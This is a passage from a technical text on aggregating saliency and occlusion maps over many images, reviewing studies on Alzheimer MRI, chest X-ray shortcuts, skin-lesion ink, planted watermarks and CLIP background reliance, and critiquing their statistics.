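In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) registered 969 scans from 344 people, 193 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to distinguish patients from healthy controls, and it reached 77% accuracy. They then averaged the saliency maps separately for 30 patients and 30 controls whose scans they had not used for training.

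Two of their four methods used occlusion. One moved a cube measuring 40 voxels per side, or 4 centimetres at the template's resolution, through the scan. The other used an anatomical atlas to cover one whole brain area at a time. The researchers calculated each area's share by adding up its values in the mean map and dividing by the total for the whole brain. In patients, the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain, had the largest share under both methods, with 12.1% for the cube and 29.7% for whole areas. The inferior temporal gyrus, just below it, came second with 9.2% and 14.8%.

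Rieke and colleagues had no known right answer to compare these results with, so they checked them against the medical literature, which links the temporal lobe to Alzheimer's disease. The agreement is encouraging, but finding a plausible location is weaker evidence than recovering a planted shortcut would be. Each area's share is also a sum over its voxels, so a large area can rank highly even if each voxel's value is modest.

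The two gradient-based methods gave a more even spread, with no area above 7.0%. The researchers point out that a patch never covers the whole of a large region, so occlusion misses evidence spread widely over the cortex. Covering one area at a time gave the temporal lobe very high values and most other structures hardly any. The treatment of signs may have contributed to the difference, because the researchers took absolute values of the gradients but used plain differences for occlusion, so only the occlusion values could cancel in the average.

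Registration aligns anatomy, but the model can still use different evidence for different people. Rieke and colleagues found strong relevance in the temporal lobe for some brains, while for others the cortex was crucial. Their average over 30 patients does not show how many belonged to each group. The 2026 dementia study mentioned earlier averaged occlusion maps over 100 people, which could also hide differences between them.

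Chest X-rays have a less consistent layout. The lungs are usually in the middle, and technicians often place a small metal token near a corner to mark the patient's left or right side. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which of three hospital systems an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

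This matters because a model can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Across these two systems, ranking patients by hospital alone would place a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia about 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

To find which parts of an X-ray the network used to identify the hospital, Zech and colleagues used its last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, they calculated the probability of "NIH" from that cell's features alone, then averaged these probabilities over 100 NIH X-rays. The corners contributed especially strongly, and maps of individual images showed that the network had learned to detect the metal tokens.

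The researchers also counted the cells in each image that identified NIH with at least 95% certainty. The average was 35.7 of 49, with a range of 21 to 49. This is a share above a threshold, but of the positions within each image rather than of the images at each position. It shows that, on average, most of an image contained signs of its origin, not just the part with the tokens.

These were activation maps, which do not measure the effect of removing part of the image. An occlusion map might well have been almost blank, because covering one corner would leave dozens of other informative cells. However, the cells are not independent, because each cell's features also depend on the surrounding pixels.

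### A mean map built into the model

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) makes the mean map part of the classifier. For each medical finding, the network first produces a map of the changes that would make an X-ray look free of that finding. A linear classifier then makes the prediction from a reduced version of this map. During training, a penalty pulls the maps of positive images towards one learned map, called a class centre, and those of negative images towards another. The penalty is the squared distance between each map and its class centre. The mean of a set of maps has the smallest average squared distance to them, so each class centre approximates a mean map.

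The researchers tested this by planting a shortcut, the text "CXR-ROOM1", in half of the training images that showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The text was clearly readable in the positive class centre for cardiomegaly, so it was probably in much the same place in each image. It was also faintly visible in the centre for edema, a build-up of fluid, although they had not planted it for that finding. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two conditions tend to occur together, in which case the text would also have helped to predict edema.

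They report a score of 0.747 for how well the class centre captured the text, but they describe it in two ways. They define it as the share of the most important 10% of pixels that lie on the text, and later discuss it as the share of the text's pixels that fall within that 10%. The images have 102,400 pixels, so the text would have to cover more than 7,600 of them under the first reading. The second reading seems more likely for a short label.

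When they retrained the model with a penalty for map values outside the central region, the score fell to 0.002. Part of this drop is expected, because the penalty directly discourages values where the text is. The part of the network that draws the map still receives the whole image, so the text could in principle change the map's centre. Adding the text to clean X-rays and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test.

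Attri-Net does not explain an existing classifier, because its class centres come from training a new model. In its basic form, it classified about as well as a standard network on two of the three X-ray collections and slightly better on the third. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work more easily on images with relatively fixed structures, such as chest X-rays. A set of horse photographs with five tags in each corner would be a harder test.

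### Bubbles

Psychologists were pooling partial views by position more than a decade before Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion maps. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, proposed a method for finding out which parts of a picture people use to recognise it. The picture is hidden except for a few randomly placed holes, the bubbles, and the viewer has to identify it from what remains. After many trials, researchers calculate for each position

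$$P_u = \frac{\text{correct trials in which } u \text{ was visible}}{\text{all trials in which } u \text{ was visible}}$$

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, tested 45 people on pictures of ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group of 15 named the person, another judged gender and the third judged whether the face was expressive. The researchers adjusted the number of bubbles to keep accuracy at 75%, so a position that made no difference would have a value of about 0.75. They analysed the last 500 trials from each person, or 7,500 per task. On average, people needed 33 bubbles to identify a face, 20 to judge gender and 15 to judge expression. The finest details they used were around the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, but only around the mouth for expression.

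Because bubbles reveal random combinations of regions, the method can detect redundant evidence that a standard occlusion map misses. Suppose a viewer answers correctly exactly when at least one of two regions is visible, and each region is independently visible in half of the trials. The viewer is right in 1 − 0.5² = 75% of all trials but in 100% of the trials that show either given region, so both regions stand out. Covering one region at a time would not change the viewer's answers.

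Now suppose the viewer needs both regions, and each is visible in 86.6% of trials. Overall accuracy is again 75%, and both regions again stand out, with values of 0.866. The map marks the same two regions for both viewers, although the first needs only one of them and the second needs both. Murray and Gold (2004) raised a related objection in a debate about the method. They had shown that a rule Gosselin and Schyns used to interpret their results holds for linear observers, but not in general for non-linear ones.

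Bubbles remains in use, for example in Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues' *The eyes are central to face detection* (2026). It also depends on alignment when researchers pool trials from different pictures. For *The dual nature of the human face* (2014), researchers shifted, rotated and resized 300 computer-generated faces until the eyes, noses and mouths lined up. Alemi-Neissi and colleagues studied how rats recognise objects that vary in size, position and angle, so they could not rely on a fixed layout. According to the review *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* (2015), they made a separate set of masks for each view they tested so they could map each view on its own.

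## Averaging by named part

Researchers can also average by named part, for example by collecting the values for a dog's eyes from wherever the eyes are in each image. The photographs then don't need to line up, and a watermark counts as the same part whichever corner it is in. But someone has to decide which parts to name, and a person or a program has to find them in every image.

### The same part in five dogs

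Zeiler and Fergus tried an early version of this in the paper that introduced occlusion maps. They wanted to know whether their network implicitly matches corresponding parts of different images, such as the left eyes of two dogs. They randomly selected five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and recorded how the network's internal features changed.

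Write $x_i^l$ for the feature values at layer $l$ for photograph $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ for the values after covering the part. The change is $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$. The researchers kept only the sign of each change and compared every pair of photographs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \text{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. A low value means that covering the part pushes the same features in the same direction in different dogs. The published scores are averages:

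| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, covering an eye had a more consistent effect than covering random parts of the dog. The evidence for the nose is weaker, because its margin of error overlaps with that of the random parts. At layer 7 there was little difference, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence".

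Position may explain some of the result. Features in layer 5 still correspond roughly to places in the image, and the left eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places. If the random patches were more scattered, covering them would have changed different features from one photograph to the next, even in a network that did not distinguish eyes from ears. Covering the same arbitrary coordinates in all five photographs would have been a better control.

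*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) later supported the general idea. It used network features to align different objects of the same class and measured how accurately the alignments predicted the positions of marked points. On average, the network features did at least as well as SIFT, an older hand-designed way of describing image patches. But neither experiment measured class scores, so they don't show whether a network that can match eyes across dogs relies on eyes to recognise a dog.

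### Ink on skin photographs

Pfau and colleagues applied the idea to saliency maps in their work on skin-lesion classifiers. Doctors often mark the site of a biopsy with ink, which could become a shortcut to the diagnosis. The researchers had 12,563 photographs and used a segmentation network, a program that assigns each pixel to a category, to find the ink. If $A$ is the set of inked pixels in an image and $g_p$ is the saliency of pixel $p$, the image's score is

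$$m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} g_p$$

They call the average of $m$ over many images global saliency. Their rank-based alternative is the share of the most salient 2% of pixels that lies on ink. This share depends on how much ink there is. Ink that covers 10% of the pixels would score about 0.10 even if the most salient pixels were scattered at random.

In a classifier trained on the original data, saliency on ink differed between diagnoses and was consistently high for melanoma. To test whether saliency on ink could predict mistakes, the researchers calculated accuracy on the images with the least of it, then recalculated accuracy as they added images with progressively more. They did this separately for two groups of diagnoses and measured the trend with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

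For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, accuracy rose as images with more saliency on ink were included (tau = 0.806). For all other diagnoses, accuracy fell (tau = −0.889). This would be expected if the model treats ink as evidence for those two conditions, since ink would then help when one of them is the right answer and mislead the model otherwise. Pooling all diagnoses can fail because these trends run in opposite directions. On the whole validation set, two of the four combinations of saliency method and averaging rule did not predict errors.

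The correlations look stronger than the evidence behind them. Each set of images contains all the previous ones, so accuracy changes gradually and a steady trend is easy to get. The researchers also chose the two groups after seeing which diagnoses had high saliency on ink.

It is also unclear why the model would associate ink with melanoma. Ink appears in 58% of the melanoma photographs, compared with 66% of the whole collection and 74% of the basal cell carcinomas. If the model had learned only how often ink goes with each diagnosis, ink should count slightly against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may look like skin pigment, but say this needs further experiments.

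They also trained a model on data in which ink was equally common in every diagnosis. The variance in ink saliency between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). If ink resembles pigment, equalising its frequency might not remove the bias.

A more direct test replaced everything except the ink with the image's average colour. The original model kept its prediction for 52% of these pictures, even though the lesion was gone. The model trained on the balanced data switched to "Other", a category for less common diagnoses, for 79% of them. These results are probably better evidence of a difference between the models than the change in variance, although ink on a plain background is unlike any normal photograph.

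The quality of the masks is also uncertain. The researchers trained the segmentation network on 300 masks that they had made with colour rules and checked by eye. They judged its performance to be at human level on 95% of images, but had no hand-drawn masks for measuring its accuracy pixel by pixel.

### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens point out that a score for one part is hard to interpret alone. A global saliency of 15 for ink means little without the value for the lesion, or for the same ink in another model. The method also requires someone to suspect ink in advance. Their Segment Attribution Tables (SATs) therefore score many named regions, called segments, side by side, such as "eyes" or "watermark".

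Making a table for one image takes four steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines the segments. Hinns and Martens used DINO-X, which looks for whatever a text prompt names.
2. A saliency method assigns a value to every pixel.
3. For each segment, the program averages the values of its pixels and takes the absolute value of that average.
4. It ranks the segments within the image, with rank 1 for the highest value.

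In step 3, positive and negative values within a segment of one image cancel. Values from different images do not cancel as they would in a mean map, because the sign of each image's value has already been removed. The combined table can therefore show that a watermark matters, but not that it raises some predictions and lowers others.

Using ranks avoids the need for a common scale across images. Ranking before averaging also seems to work better than the reverse. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which compares regions in a similar way, found that averaging first was less informative.

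### Relative and absolute aggregation

Images rarely all contain the same segments, so Hinns and Martens offer two ways to combine their tables. Relative aggregation averages a segment's values over only the images in which the segmentation model found it. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero. If the model found the segment in $n_k$ of $n$ images, then

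$$\text{absolute mean} = \frac{n_k}{n} \times \text{relative mean}$$

In the invented set of 100 horse photographs, the source tag appears in 20 images and the head appears in all of them. With score drops as the segment values, the tag has a relative mean of 0.8 and an absolute mean of 0.16, while both means are 0.3 for the head. The tag would have to appear in more than 37.5% of the images to rank first by absolute mean.

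Both results are correct. The relative mean measures how much the tag matters when it is present, while the absolute mean measures how much it contributes across the collection. The relative mean is usually more useful for finding shortcuts because it does not rank a cue lower for being rare. However, it can put a segment at the top based on only one or two images, so it should be reported with the number of images.

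Using ranks makes the difference larger. Under absolute aggregation, a missing segment is ranked one place below the last segment in that image. Suppose the prompt also lists ten parts, such as hooves and tail, that are always visible and have no effect on the score. An image without a tag then has 11 segments, and the missing tag gets rank 12.

| Statistic | Source tag | Head | Each part with no effect |
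|---|---|---|---|
| Relative mean | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Absolute mean | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean rank, relative | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Mean rank, absolute | 9.8 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The tag is the strongest cue in the collection, but it comes last by absolute rank, behind ten parts that have no effect (tied parts each get the average of the ranks they share). If the prompt had named only the head and the tag, the tag's absolute rank would have been 1.8. Absolute rank therefore depends on how many other parts the prompt names.

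### Dogs and climbers

Hinns and Martens first tried their tables on VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, with the chihuahua, fire engine and zebra photographs. They asked ChatGPT for twelve regions typical of each class and removed any that were too abstract or hard to detect. For chihuahuas, the top segments were all related to the face, and the eyes ranked highest.

This is plausible, but nobody knows the right answer for VGG16. Six saliency methods largely agreed on the chihuahuas, but they all used the same segmentation, and the main charts use absolute ranks. A segment that DINO-X often missed would therefore rank low under every method. Hinns and Martens themselves warn that the agreement can be misleading.

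The main chihuahua result also relied on Deep Taylor decomposition, a saliency method related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the method's maps do not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Those layers help determine which class the network predicts, so the ranking may partly show what stands out in a dog photograph rather than what makes the network predict "chihuahua".

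The next test used Biased Action Recognition, a dataset of photographs of people performing actions. The training photographs show each action in a typical setting, such as climbers on rock walls and divers underwater. The test photographs show the same actions in other settings. Hinns and Martens trained one network on the biased data and another on a mixture that included some of the test photographs.

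The comparison of the two networks covers climbing, diving and fishing. The person was the most influential segment in only one of the six tables. In all three classes, the person had more influence on the second network than on the first, while settings such as rock and water generally had less. This is the expected direction. Comparing two models is more informative than looking at one, but the second network's training also used random cropping and flipping, so the change in photographs may not explain the whole difference. The charts also compare the models' average saliency values, which may not be on the same scale.

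### Watermarked zebras

The most informative test used a planted shortcut. Hinns and Martens added a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures in a set of ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras. The watermark's text varied, but its colour and size stayed the same. They trained several networks on sets with different shares of marked zebras, then made tables from test images in which the zebras carried a watermark.

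The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence when at least 15% of the training zebras had one, but even with 25% marked, the networks' accuracy on clean and marked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the share rose further, the gap grew to 50 points, while the watermark's average rank went from about 2.3 to 1.5. The eyes also ranked highly across the networks, so most networks were learning real features of the animals as well as the watermark.

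The experiment shows that averaging by name can detect a shortcut whose position varies. However, Hinns and Martens had replaced the least influential segment in the prompt, the neck, with "watermark", so the experiment does not show that the tables would have revealed the watermark if nobody had known about it.

Without that prompt, the watermark's pixels would belong to another segment or to none. Suppose a watermark with an average saliency of 0.8 covers 1% of a photograph and becomes part of a "background" segment that covers 50%. If the rest of the background has zero saliency, the segment's average is only 0.016, and the strongest cue in the picture would look like harmless background.

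The test images also made detection easier, because the paper describes the test set as 100% watermarked, while the 15% refers to the training data. In an ordinary collection with watermarks on 15% of the zebras, 100 photographs of them would provide about 15 values for the watermark. Relative aggregation would still give it a high average, but it could fall to the bottom of the absolute ranking, as with the horses.

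The comparison with accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The network that relied entirely on watermarks scored 100% on the marked test set by labelling marked pictures "zebra" and unmarked ones "horse", so the horses must have had no watermarks. On such a test, relying on watermarks can only raise accuracy, and it can't raise it much when the network already recognises most zebras. Testing on watermarked horses would probably have revealed the problem at a lower training share, without any saliency maps.

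### Size, borders and names

The ranking also depends on how the segmentation divides the image. Suppose a dog's eyes have a total saliency of 0.1 over 100 pixels, and its whole head has 0.5 over 2,000 pixels. The eyes then have four times the head's average saliency (0.001 against 0.00025), although the head's total is five times as large. Segment Attribution Tables ranked segments by average, which favours small segments with concentrated saliency. This may be part of the reason the chihuahua's eyes came first.

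*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) shows that the size of a brain area can affect its score. The researchers trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and used a brain atlas to divide its LRP maps into named areas. They scored each area by the sum of its values, by the average per voxel, and by the ratio to the same area in healthy people. The sums closely followed the size of the areas.

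They then changed a setting of the saliency method and compared the ten highest-scoring areas before and after. The list was most stable for sums, less stable for averages, and fairly unstable for ratios. Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer one score over another, because the sizes of the areas don't change with the setting, so a ranking that mostly reflects size would be stable even if it revealed little about the network.

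Borders affect the average most in small segments. Hinns and Martens widened every mask by two pixels because the outlines were often too tight and saliency tended to peak at segment edges. The extra border nearly doubles the area of a 10 by 10 segment, from 100 to 196 pixels, but adds only about 8% to a 100 by 100 segment. It can raise a small segment's average if it contains a bright edge, or lower it if it contains plain background.

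When a saliency method scores whole regions, the way the image is divided can change the map. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compared versions of one method that used a rectangular grid, groups of nearby pixels with similar colours, and regions that follow meaningful objects. The heatmaps differed, and the paper favoured those from the meaningful regions, partly based on how well they fitted the objects. However, if a model relies on the background, its map should not fit the object.

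A well-drawn segment can still have the wrong name. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, labelled the parts of objects in a small set of photographs and used a program to transfer the labels to similar images. Across 158 ImageNet categories, the program named an average of 84.28% of segments correctly. Accuracy was 95% for sports cars and 84% for Walker hounds.

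Errors at that rate can reverse a close ranking. Suppose a dog's ears have a true average of 0.30 and its nose 0.27. If 16% of the segments called "ears" are patches of fur with no effect, the measured average for the ears falls to about 0.25, below the nose. More photographs would not help, because the same share of names would still be wrong. In brain scans, the atlas never fits an individual patient exactly, and tissue loss in Alzheimer's disease probably makes the fit worse for the patients of most interest.

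The choice of names can also exclude a shortcut. In part of their work, Rathore and Tadepalli described images by spatial relations between parts, such as a head above a body. They left out relations involving the background because they did not consider them meaningful, and the remaining explanations covered fewer images. Leaving out the background makes the results easier to read, but it would exclude shortcuts such as the rock walls and playing fields in Biased Action Recognition.

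### Concepts inside the network

Some properties, such as stripes, have no clear outline to segment. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a 2018 method, defines them with example images instead. It finds a direction in the network's internal features that separates pictures of a concept from other pictures, then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the class score. This gives a single number for the whole class, but because TCAV uses only the sign of each effect, a concept with a weak effect can score as highly as one with a strong effect.

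*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) also measures the size of a concept's effect on the class score and locates the concept in the image. The method compares the average features of the example images with those of other images to weight each feature map by how closely it goes with the concept. It uses these weights to make a heatmap of where the network detects the concept. It then divides the class score among the internal features and adds up the shares that belong to the concept in those places.

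To get a value for a whole class, the researchers averaged over 200 images. If a concept appears only sometimes, they used only images that contain it. For example, they measured the importance of "pews" for the class "church" on pictures of church interiors. They chose this method, which corresponds to relative aggregation, so that the result would not depend on how common the concept is. The values for different concepts can overlap, as with "car" and "wheel", so their sum does not show how much of the score the concepts explain together.

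De Santis and colleagues tested the method on cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z to a share of each class's training images, from 0% to 100%, and trained a separate network for each share. They then put the wrong letters on 200 test images per class. If a network still recognised the objects, it must rely more on the objects than on the letters.

The averages mostly matched the networks' behaviour. As the share of tagged training images rose, accuracy on zebras with the wrong letter fell. The average for "zebra" also fell, while the average for the "C" square on those zebras rose. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters in most of the networks, so it could not show which mattered more.

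The "Z" square had a value close to zero in the network trained entirely on tagged images. This was correct, because the network labelled anything without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. But someone who looked only at the "Z" square might have concluded that the network had learned to recognise zebras. An average over a named part cannot directly show that a model relies on the part's absence.

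### Covering the named part

Occlusion can also measure the effect of a named part directly, by covering the whole part in many images and averaging the drops in class probability. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a model that compares images with text. For a concept such as "smiling", the method selects the 50 images that best match the description, finds and covers the matching patches in each, and averages the drops.

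The average uses only the 50 best matches, so it describes clear examples of the concept, not typical ones. The method also divides the average by the standard deviation of the drops, to penalise concepts that it measures unreliably. This can hide a shortcut whose effect really varies. A cue with an average drop of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 1, while a cue with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 2.

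To check their method, Hide and Seek, Tokas and colleagues covered known parts of celebrity photographs using existing outlines and averaged the resulting drop over 100 images for each concept. Across three networks, TCAV's scores had rank correlations of only 0.19 to 0.32 with these drops. Hide and Seek agreed better, unsurprisingly, since the reference values also came from covering parts. They acknowledge this similarity and ran an additional experiment to address it.

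Covering a part can introduce a new cue. Rieke and colleagues suspected this in their Alzheimer's study, where the patch may have resembled lost brain tissue and raised the probability of disease in some areas. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid the problem by using computer-generated birds, which allow them to draw the same bird without its beak. They also include birds with missing parts in the training data so that such pictures are not unusual for the network.

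Hesse and colleagues test whether the saliency inside a part predicts how much the class score drops when that part is removed. For each bird, they add up the saliency within the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, then compare the sums with the drops. They still remove only one part at a time, so if the beak and the tail are redundant evidence, a saliency map that correctly marks both would be rated poorly.

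## Counting what changes when a part is removed

Researchers can cover a named part in each image and count how often the predicted class changes, in addition to averaging the drop in the model's score. The count needs no saliency map and no common scale across images, because the predicted class for each image either changes or stays the same.

Suppose a collection has $n$ images and a part, such as a watermark, appears in $n_k$ of them. For image $i$, let $d_i$ be the drop in the class score after removing the part, and let $F_i$ be 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it does not. An image without the part has nothing to remove, so both values are zero. There are then four statistics:

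| | Over all images | Over images with the part |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F_i$ | $\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i F_i$ |
| Mean drop | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$ | $\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i d_i$ |

The left column corresponds to absolute aggregation and the right column to relative aggregation, so the choice of column can again reverse a ranking. Suppose 10 of 100 horse photographs carry a watermark and 80 show grass. Removing the watermark lowers the "horse" probability by 0.5 on average and changes the predicted class in 6 images. Removing the grass lowers the probability by 0.1 on average and changes the predicted class in 8.

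| Statistic | Watermark | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, all images | 6% | 8% |
| Flip rate, images with the part | 60% | 10% |
| Mean drop, all images | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mean drop, images with the part | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Removing grass from the whole collection would change more predictions than removing any other part, so grass ranks first over all images. But the watermark ranks first when each part is scored only on the images that contain it.

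Flip rate and mean drop can also diverge. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the prediction unchanged, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many images were close calls before the part was removed. ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds, so a small drop can let another breed overtake the original. It helps to report both statistics and the new class, since a change from one small dog to another means less than a change from "dog" to "tennis ball".

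### Counterfactual Frequency tables

In their 2024 paper, Hinns and Martens count flips by the name of the part. They call an edited image a counterfactual if the model assigns it to a different class from the original. Making a Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) table takes four steps:

1. A segmentation program divides each image into named segments.
2. An edit function changes a segment, for example by blurring it, shifting its colour or replacing it with generated content.
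3. The classifier labels the edited image, and the program records whether the class has changed.
4. The program counts the changes for each segment name across the dataset.

If $c_x$ is the original class of image $x$ and $g(x, S)$ is the class after editing segment $S$, the count for the name $l$ is

$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_x \sum_{S \in x} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{name}(S) = l \ \text{and}\ g(x, S) \neq c_x\big)$$

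An image with two trees can therefore add 2 to the count for "tree", if editing either one changes the class.

The framework allows a search for the smallest set of segments that changes the class when edited together. In the published experiments, Hinns and Martens edited only one segment at a time and recorded every edit that changed the class. For an image with 10 segments, editing one at a time takes 11 runs of the classifier, compared with 170 for the 13 by 13 occlusion map described earlier. Trying all pairs would add 45 runs, and there are 1,023 possible combinations of one or more segments.

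An image gets no explanation if no single edit changes its class, which is likely when two parts are redundant. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that coverage is a weakness, but they do not report how many images went unexplained or how long the method took. Generating new content is probably the slowest step, since the program has to do it separately for each segment.

They tried the method on four datasets. In the simplest, they gave each of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST collection its own background colour, and a network trained on these images reached nearly 100% accuracy. Changing the background to the next digit's colour produced a frequency of 100% for every digit. If this frequency is a share of all flips, as in some of their other tables, it doesn't show how often predictions flipped. The background was the only segment they edited, so it would account for 100% of the flips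 however few there were.

The same issue affects Hinns and Martens' results for Biased Action Recognition, the dataset in which the training photographs of climbers show rock walls. A simple network scored 99.43% on the training photographs and 21.41% on the test set, so it had clearly learned something that did not carry over to the test set. When they blurred segments of the training photographs, rock accounted for 46.2% of the flips for climbing, followed by trees with 11.7%. But 6 flips out of 13 would also be 46.2%, so this figure does not show how many climbing photographs depend on rock. In one of the other classes, the most common segment name had only two flips.

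The size of the blurred region may also explain part of the result. A rock wall can fill most of a photograph, and blurring that much of a picture could change almost any network's prediction. Blurring a random region of the same size would be a useful comparison.

In ImageNet images of rowing boats, the researchers used an image generator to replace water with grass. This changed the prediction of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, for 68.8% of the segments named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". These rates probably overstate how much the network relies on water, because the edit also adds grass, which is evidence for other classes. In one picture, the generator also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text.

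The fourth test used a planted shortcut. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse photographs in a training set of horses and zebras, or 5% of all the images. They calculated flip rates with both denominators:

| Segment | Flip rate, all images | Flip rate, images with the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | under 15% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |

The watermark ranks seventh over all images, at 1.2%, but first over the images that contain the segment, at 24.5%. Dividing the first percentage by the second suggests that the segmentation program found a watermark in about 4.9% of the images, close to the true 5%.

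The watermark's lead is narrow, though. "Banner" has a flip rate of 23.8%, "rock" 21.7% and "sand" 21.2%. The table includes any segment found in at least 20 images, so a rate of 23.8% could come from just 5 flips in 21 images. Someone who did not know about the watermark would have had little reason to pick it out from this list. The researchers also had to prompt the segmentation program to look for watermarks, as with Segment Attribution Tables.

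In a version with watermarks on 25% of the images, spread evenly over the corners, Hinns and Martens split the watermark's flips by position. The shares were 29.6% for the bottom left, 25.9% for the top left and 22.2% for each corner on the right. They see a slight skew to the left and consider it a reason for further analysis. But the percentages match 8, 7, 6 and 6 flips out of 27, which is close to the most even split possible.

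### Removing regions from CLIP

CoF tables need a list of names before the counting starts. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) instead derives the regions from the model's own features. The paper studies CLIP, a type of model that scores how well an image matches a text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with each class name.

The CLIP models in their study use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers' method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), groups patches with similar embeddings into regions (seven in their published example). The sky patches might form one region and the bird patches another.

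To remove a region, CCI changes the network's attention, the weights that control how much information each patch receives from the others. It sets the raw attention scores for the region's patches to minus infinity in every layer. The softmax function turns these scores into weights of exactly zero, so no information flows from the region, although the pixels stay the same. If $s$ is the match between the image and the text and $s_k$ is the match without region $k$, the region's importance is

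$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the weights of one image add up to 1, but discards the absolute size of the drops. It also works badly when removing some regions improves the match. If two regions have drops of 0.05 and −0.04, for example, their weights would be 5 and −4.

To summarise a dataset, Agarwal and colleagues looked only at images that CLIP got wrong. They used a segmentation program to separate the object from the background, then attributed each error to one or the other, depending on where the important regions lay. For errors attributed to the object, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

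Agarwal and colleagues first examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark that uses drops in accuracy to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The researchers attribute 6.23% of the errors on easy images and 7.26% of those on hard images to the background. They call these shares nearly identical and conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background.

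The comparison again depends on the denominator. As a share of all images, background errors rise from 2.0% in the easy set to 3.4% in the hard set, an increase of about 70%. The researchers are right that most of the extra errors on hard images have other causes, but background errors were also more common on those images.

They then built COVAR, a dataset in which they could control the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. This gave 33,000 images. They made 11 more versions of each by changing the size, viewpoint, position or orientation, for a total of 396,000.

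Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model by an average of 23.78 percentage points. Accuracy on chimpanzees and warplanes hardly changed, but it fell by more than 50% on alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). Some of the drop may come from flaws in the edited images rather than the new backgrounds.

Across 18 CLIP variants, the background accounted for 14.0% to 36.0% of errors on these images. When the researchers shrank the object and generated more scenery around it, the range rose to 28.4% to 50.7%. In one case, CLIP recognised an African elephant at its original size, but labelled it "freight car" when it was smaller and on a railway track.

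For one of the larger variants, background errors rose from about 6% of all images to about 20%. The method may account for part of this increase. The researchers enlarged the canvas by a factor of up to eight. If this refers to its width, an object that filled the original picture would cover only about 3 of 196 patches. The background regions would be far larger, so removing them could have a greater effect, and any important region would be more likely to overlap the background.

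Larger models were more accurate but still made many background errors. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. This holds for one pair of models trained on the same data, where background errors made up 30.5% of errors on shrunken objects with small patches and 50.7% with large ones. But in a similar pair from OpenAI, the model with larger patches had the lower share of background errors in seven of the eight groups of images.

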